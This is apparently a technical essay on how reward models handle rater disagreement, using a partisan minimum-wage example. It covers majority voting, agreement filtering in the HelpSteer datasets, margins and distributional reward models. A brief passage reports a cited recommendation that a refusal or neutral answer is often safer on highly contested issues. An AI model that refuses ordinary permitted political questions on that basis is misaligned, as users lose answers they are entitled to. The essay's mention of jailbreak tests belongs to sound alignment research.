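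Training uses raters' comparisons between answers, not the satisfaction figures. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average satisfaction. Comparisons do give the right order if raters' departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. A partisan split breaks that condition because satisfaction with L is 1 or 0, depending on the rater's side, while satisfaction with M is 0.8 for everyone.

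*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example alone, always giving L yields a ratio of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33.

Their bounds rest on a particular picture of raters. Each rater's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each rater chooses with some randomness, preferring x to y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−k(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is that rater's own satisfaction. The number k measures how reliably raters pick the answer they like better. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the training penalty.) The bounds also assume unlimited votes from independently drawn raters. Let

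D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

If each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many possible answers. With several comparisons per rater, the limit still holds for any rule that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer. The Borda rule guarantees a distortion of at most D², and therefore so does standard reward modelling without a penalty for leaving the starting model. For large k, their worst-case distortion is at least about k, or roughly twice D. Gölz and colleagues suggest a k of about 4.6, at which a rater picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 percent of the time. At that value, D is 2.34 and D² is about 5.5.

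A small example shows why some loss is unavoidable. In a population of 100 raters, 19 get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 81 get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. With k at 4.6, the strong preference of the 19 offsets the weak, erratic preference of the 81, so the votes on every pair of answers split about evenly. No voting rule can then identify the special answer, even though its average satisfaction is more than twice that of any other.

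Limiting how far the chatbot may move from its starting model makes the worst case for standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which raters mostly compare two answers with a third that the starting model almost never gives. Each answer's score then depends on how it fares against the third, although the chatbot effectively has to choose between the first two. The distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently. These worst cases were built for a proof, and it is an open question how often ordinary preference data come near them.

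Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a single score, achieves D in all these settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average. That guarantee wouldn't protect M in the minimum-wage pool, however, because L beats both rivals outright. Without a limit on movement, Nash learning would choose L every time.

M loses because the raters are perfectly consistent. If they chose as Gölz and colleagues assume, with k at 4.6, left-leaning raters would pick L over M only 71 percent of the time, because they like the two almost equally. Right-leaning raters would pick M over L 98 percent of the time. M would then win 56 percent of its comparisons with L and come first under both majority labels from a large panel and a single averaged score. L regains the highest average score only when left-leaning raters choose it over M more than about 87 percent of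 the time. Occasional inconsistency carries information about how much people care, even though it looks like a defect in the data. Asking the same raters twice would show the developer whether the raters in this pool are consistent.

Another way to reduce distortion is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one chatbot to vary its answers according to the groups a user belongs to. Given enough votes, they guarantee a distortion of at most D within every group at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Applied to the minimum wage, the method could give left-leaning users L and right-leaning users R, for an average satisfaction of 1. Few people object to tailored answers about coffee,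 but in politics tailoring means telling each side what it already believes, which shows how much the argument depends on satisfaction being the right thing to maximize.

### The case for majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It always gives a result, even if that result is a tie; it ignores who cast which vote; it doesn't favour either option in advance; and if the vote is tied, one rater switching towards an option makes that option win. Any rule that gives a different verdict on L against R has to break one of these conditions, for example by giving some raters' votes more weight.

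May's theorem supports majority labels better than it supports the averaged score, because the theorem covers choices between two options and majority labels compare two answers at a time. When fitted to three or more answers, the averaged score can violate even a weaker standard, that an answer most raters rank first should win. An and colleagues note this problem with Borda-like scoring. It occurs in the pool that rejects R, where M wins although 60 of the 100 raters rank L first. With three answers, majority labels can also be impossible to combine into a consistent ranking, because majorities can prefer L to M, M to R and R to L.

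Majority voting is also simple. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with several language models, uses it because it is easy to interpret and has no settings to tune. The paper also cites studies in which majority voting outperformed more complex statistical models when 10 to 20 fairly reliable annotators judged each item. Those studies concern labels with a right answer, so they provide little evidence about value judgments. But a developer who has to explain a chatbot's stance to the public can describe a majority vote in one sentence.

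Majority labels are also harder for a minority to manipulate than an averaged score. As long as the 60 left-leaning raters vote consistently, the other 40 cannot stop L from winning both of its contests. With an averaged score, Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a well-known problem in Borda elections. If 21 of the 40 right-leaning raters pretended to prefer M to R, M would finish with 121 points to L's 120, and those raters would get an answer they rate at 0.8 instead of one they rate at 0. This strategy is probably rare today, because paid raters seldom know how others vote or which answers are in contention. It would be more tempting to a political group that knew its votes were shaping a widely used chatbot.

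### Permanent minorities, strong feelings and an unelected pool

Majority voting can make the same raters lose every time. Suppose 100 raters judge answers on ten issues, each of which splits them 60 to 40. If raters' positions on different issues were unrelated, the average rater would lose four times. With two fixed camps, the same 40 raters would lose all ten. Defenders of majority rule can reply that real coalitions shift, since some Republicans favour a higher minimum wage and some Democrats oppose it. A developer who records who cast each vote can check this by counting how often each rater loses.

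Majority voting is harder to defend for reward models than for legislatures. A legislature votes on each bill, while a reward model generalizes from the issues its raters judged. If answers from one side usually win, the model may learn to favour that side on other issues too. A party that loses an election can also campaign for the next one, but right-leaning raters cannot become a majority of the pool unless the developer recruits more of them.

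Votes also don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but a few lose information they need to afford college. Likewise, in the minimum-wage pool, 60 raters each gain 0.2 and 40 each lose 0.8 when L replaces M.

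Siththaranjan and colleagues partly answer their own example by noting that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that rewarded strong feelings would give the most influence to the angriest raters, and to anyone willing to exaggerate. There is also no agreed way to compare one person's 0.8 with another's. M, the two-sided answer, is the best in the example only because its average satisfaction is above 0.6. If people found it evasive and rated it 0.5, L would win on average satisfaction as well as on votes.

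Shirali and colleagues still favour the average across groups of users as the goal, because any other weighted average counts some people more than others. They show that a developer can't learn that average from anonymous votes and needs to know at least which votes came from the same person. They accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight. On this view, the objection from intensity is a reason to collect better information before abandoning equal votes.

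Someone who accepts majority rule in elections can still reject it for raters. A national majority has some claim to govern because every citizen could vote, but the 60 left-leaning raters are a majority only of the people a company happened to hire. If the company had hired 40 left-leaning and 60 right-leaning raters, its chatbot would have taken the opposite stance. The obvious remedy is to recruit a pool of raters that matches the public, or to weight their votes as pollsters do.

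That remedy works best when the public is clearly on one side. If the public preferred L to R by 51 to 49, a random sample of 1,000 raters would have a majority for R about a quarter of the time. Majority labels would then reverse the chatbot's stance because of sampling error. An averaged score would move only slightly, if β is large enough to keep a small lead from growing.

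## Discarding the items raters disagree on

A developer who doesn't want 60 raters to overrule 40 can leave both sides' votes out of the training data. Developers usually do this with an agreement threshold, t. If n raters judge a pair and the more popular answer gets k of their votes, the pair stays in only if k/n is at least t. A threshold of 1 keeps only unanimous pairs, and a threshold just above one half drops only near-ties. When raters give scores instead of votes, the developer limits the difference between the highest and lowest score.

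A 75 percent agreement threshold discards all three pairs in the minimum-wage pool, because only 60 percent of raters agree on each. The reward model then learns nothing from the raters about this prompt.

Developers can discard the disputed pair, the whole prompt or the whole topic, with different results. In the pool whose right-leaning raters find R badly argued and rank the answers M, R, L, everyone prefers M to R. Discarding only disputed pairs keeps that pair and removes both pairs involving L. The reward model is then trained only to score M above R, so with a penalty on large scores it also scores M above L, although 60 raters rank L first. Discarding the whole prompt avoids this. Discarding the topic would also remove questions about what the minimum wage currently is, whose answers raters could have judged for accuracy without a partisan split.

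The threshold also needs more votes per pair than most datasets have. With three votes, 75 percent agreement means unanimity. Three raters drawn at random from the 60–40 pool would be unanimous 28 percent of the time, so the filter would keep 28 percent of such pairs. Of the pairs kept, 77 percent would be labelled L, a larger share than under three-rater majority labels.

### Filtering in public datasets

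Nvidia dropped samples with high rater disagreement from the public release of HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It hired about 1,000 US-based raters through a contractor. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points on the five-point scale, two more raters joined, and the team kept the three scores closest to one another. The contractor also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. The team then dropped samples in which the remaining scores for either of a sample's two answers still differed by more than two points. That step removed about 10 percent of the samples, and all the filtering together removed about half of the annotations. The team acknowledged that some differences came from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" and not from misunderstanding the task.

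This procedure removes scattered scores, but it would keep a purely partisan split and make it look like agreement. Suppose left-leaning raters give L five points and R one, and right-leaning raters do the reverse. If the first three raters disagree, two more join. At least three of the five must belong to the same camp, and their scores are the closest together, so the pair enters the dataset looking unanimous. In the 60–40 pool, the apparent consensus would favour L 68 percent of the time, as often as a majority label from five raters would. Removing raters who often disagree with the rest would also tend to shrink the smaller camp.

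A companion release, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), asked the same kind of raters to compare the two answers directly, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction. It dropped 10 percent of the tasks because even the three closest judgments were too far apart. It also excluded the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero, such as two slight preferences for one answer and one for the other. Agreement between raters, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Removing disagreement raises any measure of agreement, which explains some of the rise. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticizes the field for treating consensus produced this way as a sign of good data.

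Nvidia kept the filter when it moved to a larger and more international pool of raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 samples from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. They excluded samples with large disagreements, reasoning that the task was probably "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important.

Discarding disputed items seems less common than majority voting, at least in hate-speech research. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority rule and nine discarded items on which raters disagreed. They warn that discarding loses the difficult cases and may reinforce bias. Only three of the datasets reported raters' political leanings, so outsiders usually can't check whether the discarded items split by party. These datasets train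 classifiers, not chatbots, so the proportions could differ for preference data.

### Why an empty dataset doesn't make a neutral chatbot

A reward model scores any answer, including answers on subjects missing from its training data. After the developer discards the minimum-wage pairs, the scores of L, M and R depend on what the reward model learned from other prompts. For example, if raters in both camps like specific figures and L happens to contain more of them, L might score 0.2 higher than both M and R. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot would then give L 79 percent of the time. The same process could favour M if raters agree that answers on other subjects should cover both sides.

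Some evidence suggests that reward models still clearly prefer one answer when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested several reward models, including Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which Nvidia had trained on filtered HelpSteer2 data. On pairs from MultiPref, reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. This shows that filtering doesn't make a reward model indifferent, but most of the disagreements concerned style, so the result doesn't show which political side a model would favour.

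The items that remain can have a political lean. In the 60–40 pool, a left-leaning answer on another issue passes the 75 percent threshold if all the left-leaning raters and 15 of the 40 right-leaning raters (38 percent) choose it. A right-leaning answer needs all the right-leaning raters and 35 of the 60 left-leaning raters (58 percent). If raters cross party lines equally often in both directions, more of the remaining political items will favour the left, and the reward model may apply that preference to the minimum wage too.

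If L, M and R did end up with equal scores, the last stage of training would leave their relative probabilities as they were in the starting model. If half of the starting model's answers supported the raise and a tenth opposed it, the trained model's answers would split the same way. This is a realistic worry, because Ceron and colleagues found that political stances were already present in most of the base models they studied and persisted through later training. Without rater data on the issue, the chatbot's stance comes from texts that no rater judged. A developer who wants the chatbot to be neutral on the minimum wage has to measure its answers after training, whatever the filter removed.

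### Keeping contested items with less weight

A milder approach keeps every pair but multiplies its training penalty by a weight that falls as disagreement rises. The weight could be the winner's margin as a share of all votes, which is 1 for a unanimous pair and 0.2 for a 60–40 split. In the minimum-wage example, with majority labels and the penalty on large scores set at λ = 0.01, this weight would cut L's lead over M from 2.57 to about 1.5. L, the larger camp's answer, would still win, and its lead would be far more than the 0.27 it gets when the developer trains on all the votes.

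Another approach changes how large a lead the reward model should aim for. Meta introduced this method for its Llama 2 models, using raters' reports of how much better the preferred answer was. Training subtracts a margin, m, from the preferred answer's lead before calculating the penalty, so that answer must lead by an extra m to get the same result. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, based the margin on agreement between raters instead:

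m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

Here k is the number of votes for one of the answers and n is the total. The margin is 1 if the vote is unanimous, 0 if it is tied and 0.2 if it splits 60 to 40. Suppose the developer trains on every vote and considers one pair at a time. For a 60–40 pair, the margin raises the best-fitting gap only from 0.41 to 0.45. For a 90–10 pair, where the margin is 0.8, the gap grows from 2.20 to 2.91. The method therefore mainly widens the gaps for pairs on which raters agree, which leaves contested pairs with relatively less influence.

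Collecting many human votes on existing datasets would have cost too much, so Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, cast ten votes on each pair. They compared reward models on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, the correlation with those estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The test was small, and results got worse on two of the six source datasets. Political prompts pose a further problem because ten votes from one language model reflect that model's predictions of how people divide. Padmakumar and colleagues caution that synthetic votes could misrepresent groups of users.

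Later work has mostly used margins to capture how strong a preference is, with mixed results. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin from Llama 3 because the gains diminished with scale, and that the method never became standard. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, models trained from scratch scored 91.5 overall with or without a margin on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Multiplying the penalty by the strength of the preference raised the score to 92.7.

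In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue that people are poor at using a numerical scale to rate how strong their preferences are. They propose asking people which of two preferences is stronger, then using the weaker one's reward gap as the margin for the other. One version predicted preferences about eight percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative, but it gained accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) needs no extra votes, because it lowers the target margin wherever the model's own gap between two answers is small.

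Raters who split along partisan lines can disagree and still have strong preferences. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters may all say that their preferred answer on the minimum wage is "much better". A margin based on preference strength would then be large, while one based on agreement would be close to zero.

Small gaps are also ambiguous. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A pair of answers that divides raters into two committed camps then gets the same small gap as a pair of near-identical answers that no rater cares about.

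### Whether discarding avoids taking sides

The best argument for discarding disputed items is that the developer doesn't have to choose a side. Discarding also makes the training data depend less on which raters are recruited. An averaged score reverses the chatbot's stance when the pool changes from 60–40 to 40–60, but requiring 75 percent agreement removes the minimum-wage pairs from both pools. It also removes them from any other mix of the two camps that is between 26 and 74 percent left-leaning, as long as each pair gets enough votes.

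The second argument is that contested votes are noisy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues excluded them because they couldn't confidently estimate a correct preference. That makes more sense if raters misread the task than if they disagree about values. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive tweets, some of them political, attributed disagreement mainly to differences in interpretation rather than careless work. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 performed well, but the dataset also had newer answers and stricter quality checks, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the filter. Strict filtering can also waste useful information. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that training only on ratings with full consensus had the weakest effect in an experiment on toxic answers.

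The protection against an unbalanced pool disappears abruptly. If the pool is 76 percent left-leaning, all three minimum-wage pairs pass the threshold and enter the data as agreed judgments in favour of L. Pools this lopsided do occur. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 66 percent of raters were Democrats, 23 percent Republicans and 11 percent independents. If the independents sided with the Democrats on the minimum wage, agreement would reach 77 percent. For the main study, the team reserved at least six places on every item for each group. A developer who doesn't record raters' politics can't tell whether a consensus includes both parties.

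A filter is also likely to discard a larger share of political items than of other items. In the same study, raters judged whether comments on political news videos were offensive. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans, but the kappa between Democrats and independents was still only 0.43. The results also suggest that raters' politics, combined with sensitive issues such as abortion and guns, affect what they find offensive. Judging offence differs from choosing between chatbot answers, but a disagreement filter would probably remove a larger share of items about abortion and guns than about cookery or coding. General-purpose datasets contain so few political items that discarding the contested ones could remove much of what the model could learn from raters about political prompts, including points on which both camps might agree,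 such as objecting to an invented statistic or a sneering tone.

A defender of discarding can reply that the developer can fill the gap. The developer can use the threshold to find contested items, then handle them under a written policy. Zhang and colleagues note that practitioners often prefer consistent policies in these situations, such as asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. For the minimum wage, the policy might say that a neutral question should get an accurate account of both sides' cases. The developer could then give the reward model a clear signal that the raters' votes did not provide, by labeling M as the better answer in both of its pairs and leaving L and R unranked.

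The reply works, but a developer who uses it can no longer claim that nobody has chosen. Someone at the company decides that M should win, and 100 raters who all ranked another answer first have no say. Ali and colleagues similarly complain that methods that fix principles in advance bypass human disagreement and risk imposing a narrow set of values. If the company publishes its policy, outsiders can at least criticize the choice, though the policy's writers can recreate the gap by leaving out whatever divides people. A policy also can't correct a lopsided rater pool on its own, because items on which 77 percent of raters agree never reach it. The developer therefore has to select political prompts by subject as well as by how the raters voted.

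## Reward models that predict a spread of judgments

A distributional reward model preserves disagreement by predicting a range of judgments, so a developer who uses one doesn't have to outvote 40 raters or throw away everyone's votes. In the minimum-wage example, mean satisfaction is 0.6 for L, 0.8 for M and 0.4 for R. The standard deviation, which measures how far judgments typically lie from the mean, is about 0.49 for both L and R, and 0 for M.

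A model that predicts both numbers can show that L divides people and M doesn't, which a single score can't. The developer still has to decide what to do about the division, and ordinary votes often contain too little information to estimate the two numbers accurately.

### Three designs

A mean-variance reward model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that judgments follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It predicts votes with the formula

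P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is 84 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a nearly even vote always means nearly equal scores. Here the means can be far apart and the vote still close, if the spreads are wide enough.

The bell curve fits raters who differ by degree better than it fits raters split into two camps. It places most judgments of L near 0.6, a level of satisfaction that no rater has. With the true means and standard deviations, the formula predicts that 34 percent of raters prefer L to M, but 60 percent actually do.

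A categorical reward model instead predicts the share of raters at each rating. Suppose the 60 percent of raters who lean left give L five points out of five, M four and R one, while the 40 percent who lean right give L one, M four and R five. The model should then predict that 60 percent of ratings for L are fives and 40 percent are ones. Its predicted vote for A over B is the chance that a random rating for A beats a random rating for B, with ties counting half. That gives 60 percent for L over M, M over R and L over R, which matches all three votes, as no set of Bradley–Terry scores can.

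Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement as a set of complete reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers,

Σ α_j × 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)] = share of raters who prefer A

where α_j is the weight of function r_j, the weights sum to one, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, a function that ranks the answers L, M, R with a weight of 0.6 and another that ranks them R, M, L with a weight of 0.4 match every vote. The developer can then train a separate chatbot on each function.

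Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares. But Halpern and colleagues prove that small sets come close, because the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. They trained up to eight functions one after another from Llama 3 8B, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On all four datasets, two to four functions predicted the vote shares on new prompts better than the best possible single function that always scores the majority's choice higher. This comparison is weak because it treats the single function as predicting a unanimous vote on every pair. A Bradley–Terry model also outputs probabilities, and its predictions of 57, 57 and 63 percent for the minimum-wage pool are all within three points of the true shares.

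### The first experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the mean-variance and categorical models under the name distributional preference learning. They wanted to detect "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their first test was an artificial problem whose answers were numbers between 0 and 1. Satisfaction with any answer below 0.8 equalled the number itself. For answers from 0.8 upwards, satisfaction was equally likely to be twice the number or zero. The models learned from votes alone to predict wide spreads for the answers above 0.8.

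Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on both halves without indicating which instruction raters had followed for each pair. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

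| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, using the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
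| Categorical, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. With the mean as the score, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. A detailed answer to a harmful request is very good by one instruction and very bad by the other, so its mean can be high while its 1st percentile is low.

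The models' predictions also revealed a conflict in the combined data. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured this with r², the variance of the answers' means divided by that variance plus the average variance within answers. A low r² means that much of the variation in judgments comes from factors missing from the model's input. For the mean-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpful half, 0.77 on the harmless half and 0.53 on both together. In the minimum-wage example it would be 0.14, because which side a rater is on explains far more of the variation in satisfaction than which answer they read.

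These results are encouraging but only indirectly relevant to partisan splits. The raters' instructions differed between the two halves of the data, and that difference is sharper and more uniform than one between parties. Siththaranjan and colleagues also compared reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

### Detecting split items in real preference data

Zhang and colleagues tested distributional models on raters who had the same instructions and still disagreed. They used the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, holding out 500 pairs from each for testing. They fine-tuned separate reward models for each dataset from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The standard models were Bradley–Terry models and, for HelpSteer2, regression models that predict an answer's score on the five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues trained each type once on aggregated labels and once on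 every rater's judgment. They also tested two large published reward models, Skywork's 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, but only on MultiPref, because both were trained on HelpSteer2 data.

As on MultiPref, the standard models scored split HelpSteer2 pairs nearly as decisively as agreed ones. The regression model trained on aggregated labels put two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred each answer. When most raters called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86. Training on every judgment shrank the gaps in general but did not make split pairs stand out. This is compatible with L's small lead of 0.27 over M when a developer trains on all the votes, because that lead comes from fitting a pair whose votes are known. On a new pair, the model has to recognise from the text alone that people will disagree.

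Zhang and colleagues then built two distributional models. Their mean-variance model uses more of what raters reported than the original does, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. It also accounts for raters giving similar scores to similar answers. Their categorical model, a five-way classifier, predicts the share of HelpSteer2 raters who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5.

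To detect split pairs with standard models, they looked for a small gap between the scores. For mean-variance models, they compared the gap between the means with the two standard deviations. For the classifier, they multiplied the predicted share of ones by the predicted share of fives. With the ratings assumed above, that product would be 0.24 for L, close to the maximum of 0.25, and 0 for M.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen split pair gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Accuracy in the table is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer a rater preferred.

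| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every judgment | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, every judgment | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Mean-variance, original training | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
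| Mean-variance, new training | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-variance model detects disagreement better than the standard models and predicts preferences about as well, but its detection is still only modestly accurate. About 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were split, meaning raters had strong preferences on both sides. If the warning scores of split and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a developer who uses the classifier to catch half of the split pairs will also flag about 30 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 pairs, the developer would flag about 326, of which 75, or 23 percent, would be split. If the developer flagged pairs at random, 15 percent would be split.

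An AUROC below 0.5 means that the standard models tended to give split pairs slightly larger score gaps than agreed ones. For Nemotron, treating a large gap as the warning sign would have given an AUROC of 0.600, close to the mean-variance model's 0.615. So a detector may partly be picking up that strongly split pairs contain very different answers. None of these tests measured detection separately on political prompts, where it could be easier because a mention of abortion or guns is an obvious clue.

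In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) replace the bell curve, which has only one peak, with a distribution that can take any shape. They train a small network to turn random noise into a plausible score for an answer, then run it 32 times to get a sample of scores. They tested it on HelpSteer2 answers with several human ratings. Of these answers, 24 percent had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. On average, ratings would have to move 0.80 points on the five-point scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every answer. The predicted scores formed separate clusters for 63 percent of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38 percent of those whose ratings differed by at most one point, so the model often predicts a split where raters nearly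 agree.

### From a spread to a decision

Even with a perfectly predicted spread, the developer needs a rule for deciding which answer to reward. *Hidden Consensus* points out that a method designed to respect diversity can still fail to be plural if it reduces several acceptable answers to one target in the end. Four common rules for using the spread give different results in the minimum-wage example. The last column shows the results if raters found M evasive and rated it 0.5 instead of 0.8.

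| Rule | Values for L, M and R | Result | Result if M is rated 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the mean | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 | M | L |
| Reward the 10th percentile | 0, 0.8, 0 | M | M |
| Answer in proportion to first choices | 60%, 0%, 40% | L or R | L or R |
| Flag answers with a wide spread | 0.49, 0, 0.49 | The developer's policy decides | The developer's policy decides |

Rewarding the mean makes the chatbot even-handed here, because M has the highest average satisfaction. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives M 87 percent of the time. But this rule ignores the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one score per answer to raters' ratings by least squares already recovers the average, so a developer who has ratings and wants only the mean doesn't need a distributional model. A mean-variance model trained on votes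 wouldn't select M, because its formula always predicts that the answer with the higher mean wins the vote. Any fit that reproduces the 60–40 votes therefore has to give L a higher mean than M.

A low percentile protects people who strongly dislike an answer, and the choice of percentile determines how large a minority must be to block one. In the 60–40 pool, any percentile below the 40th selects M and any above it selects L. At the 10th percentile, just over a tenth of raters can block an answer that everyone else loves, and at the 1st, which worked well against jailbreaks, little more than one rater in a hundred can.

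That may be reasonable for instructions on hurting someone. On political questions, it rewards any answer that nobody hates, so M would beat L even if every rater scored M at 0.1. It is worse on factual questions that divide raters by party. A group that denies that humans cause global warming would pull down the score of the correct answer, and a vague answer that named no cause could win.

Tests on general prompts support some caution about uncertain answers. When Fang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several answers, scoring answers by a lower percentile of the predicted spread led to better choices, as judged by a separate reward model rather than by people. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score and improved selection by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Many of their prompts, such as mathematics problems, have correct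 answers, so a wide spread is more likely to reflect a mistake than a disagreement about values.

Answering in proportion to the split gives every camp a share of the chatbot's answers, but each user still gets an answer that argues for one side. Average satisfaction would be 0.52, lower than if the chatbot always gave L. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling from the set of chatbots mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable. They also describe showing the user several viewpoints or combining them into one statement. For highly contested issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the population's split.

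Flagging uses the spread only to choose which items get separate treatment. Zhang and colleagues tried this on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model judges chatbots' answers. They ranked the prompts by how divisive the classifier predicted the answers would be, and read the top 50. For 21 of these prompts, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and eight prompts were ambiguous. Flagging therefore finds some items that deserve a policy, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the same problems occur among unflagged prompts. In the minimum-wage example, the detector should flag L and R, and a policy that favours accurate two-sided answers would then select M. Current detectors miss many split items, so a developer can't rely on them to find every political prompt.

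### What anonymous votes can't reveal

All four rules assume that the predicted spread is roughly right, but many different spreads can produce the same anonymous votes. Saravanan and colleagues show that with a 60–40 vote, τ, their measure of lasting disagreement between raters, can be anywhere from 0 (every rater leans slightly towards L) to 0.96 (two fixed camps). The share of raters with no real opinion can be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, and the only further limit is that τ plus that share can't exceed 0.96. They also prove that any test based only on such votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of two situations with the same vote shares.

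Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include momentary human error as well as differences between people, so either could cause a wide predicted spread. Collecting ratings instead of votes doesn't separate the two. If L gets 60 ratings of five and 40 ratings of one, the split could still come from raters who would answer differently tomorrow.

The votes also don't measure how good each answer is. In the categorical model, M beats R by 60 to 40 and loses to L by the same margin, whether every rater gives M four points or two. L's average rating is 3.4, so M is better than L on average if it gets four points and worse if it gets two.

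L and R divide the pool equally, but a mean-variance model can't even identify the divisive answers from the votes. With M's mean and standard deviation set to 0, all three 60–40 votes fit almost exactly if L has a mean of 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.01, while R has a mean of −0.253 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes only R divisive. The votes fit just as well if L has a mean of 0.253 and a standard deviation of 1, while R has a mean of −0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which makes only L divisive.

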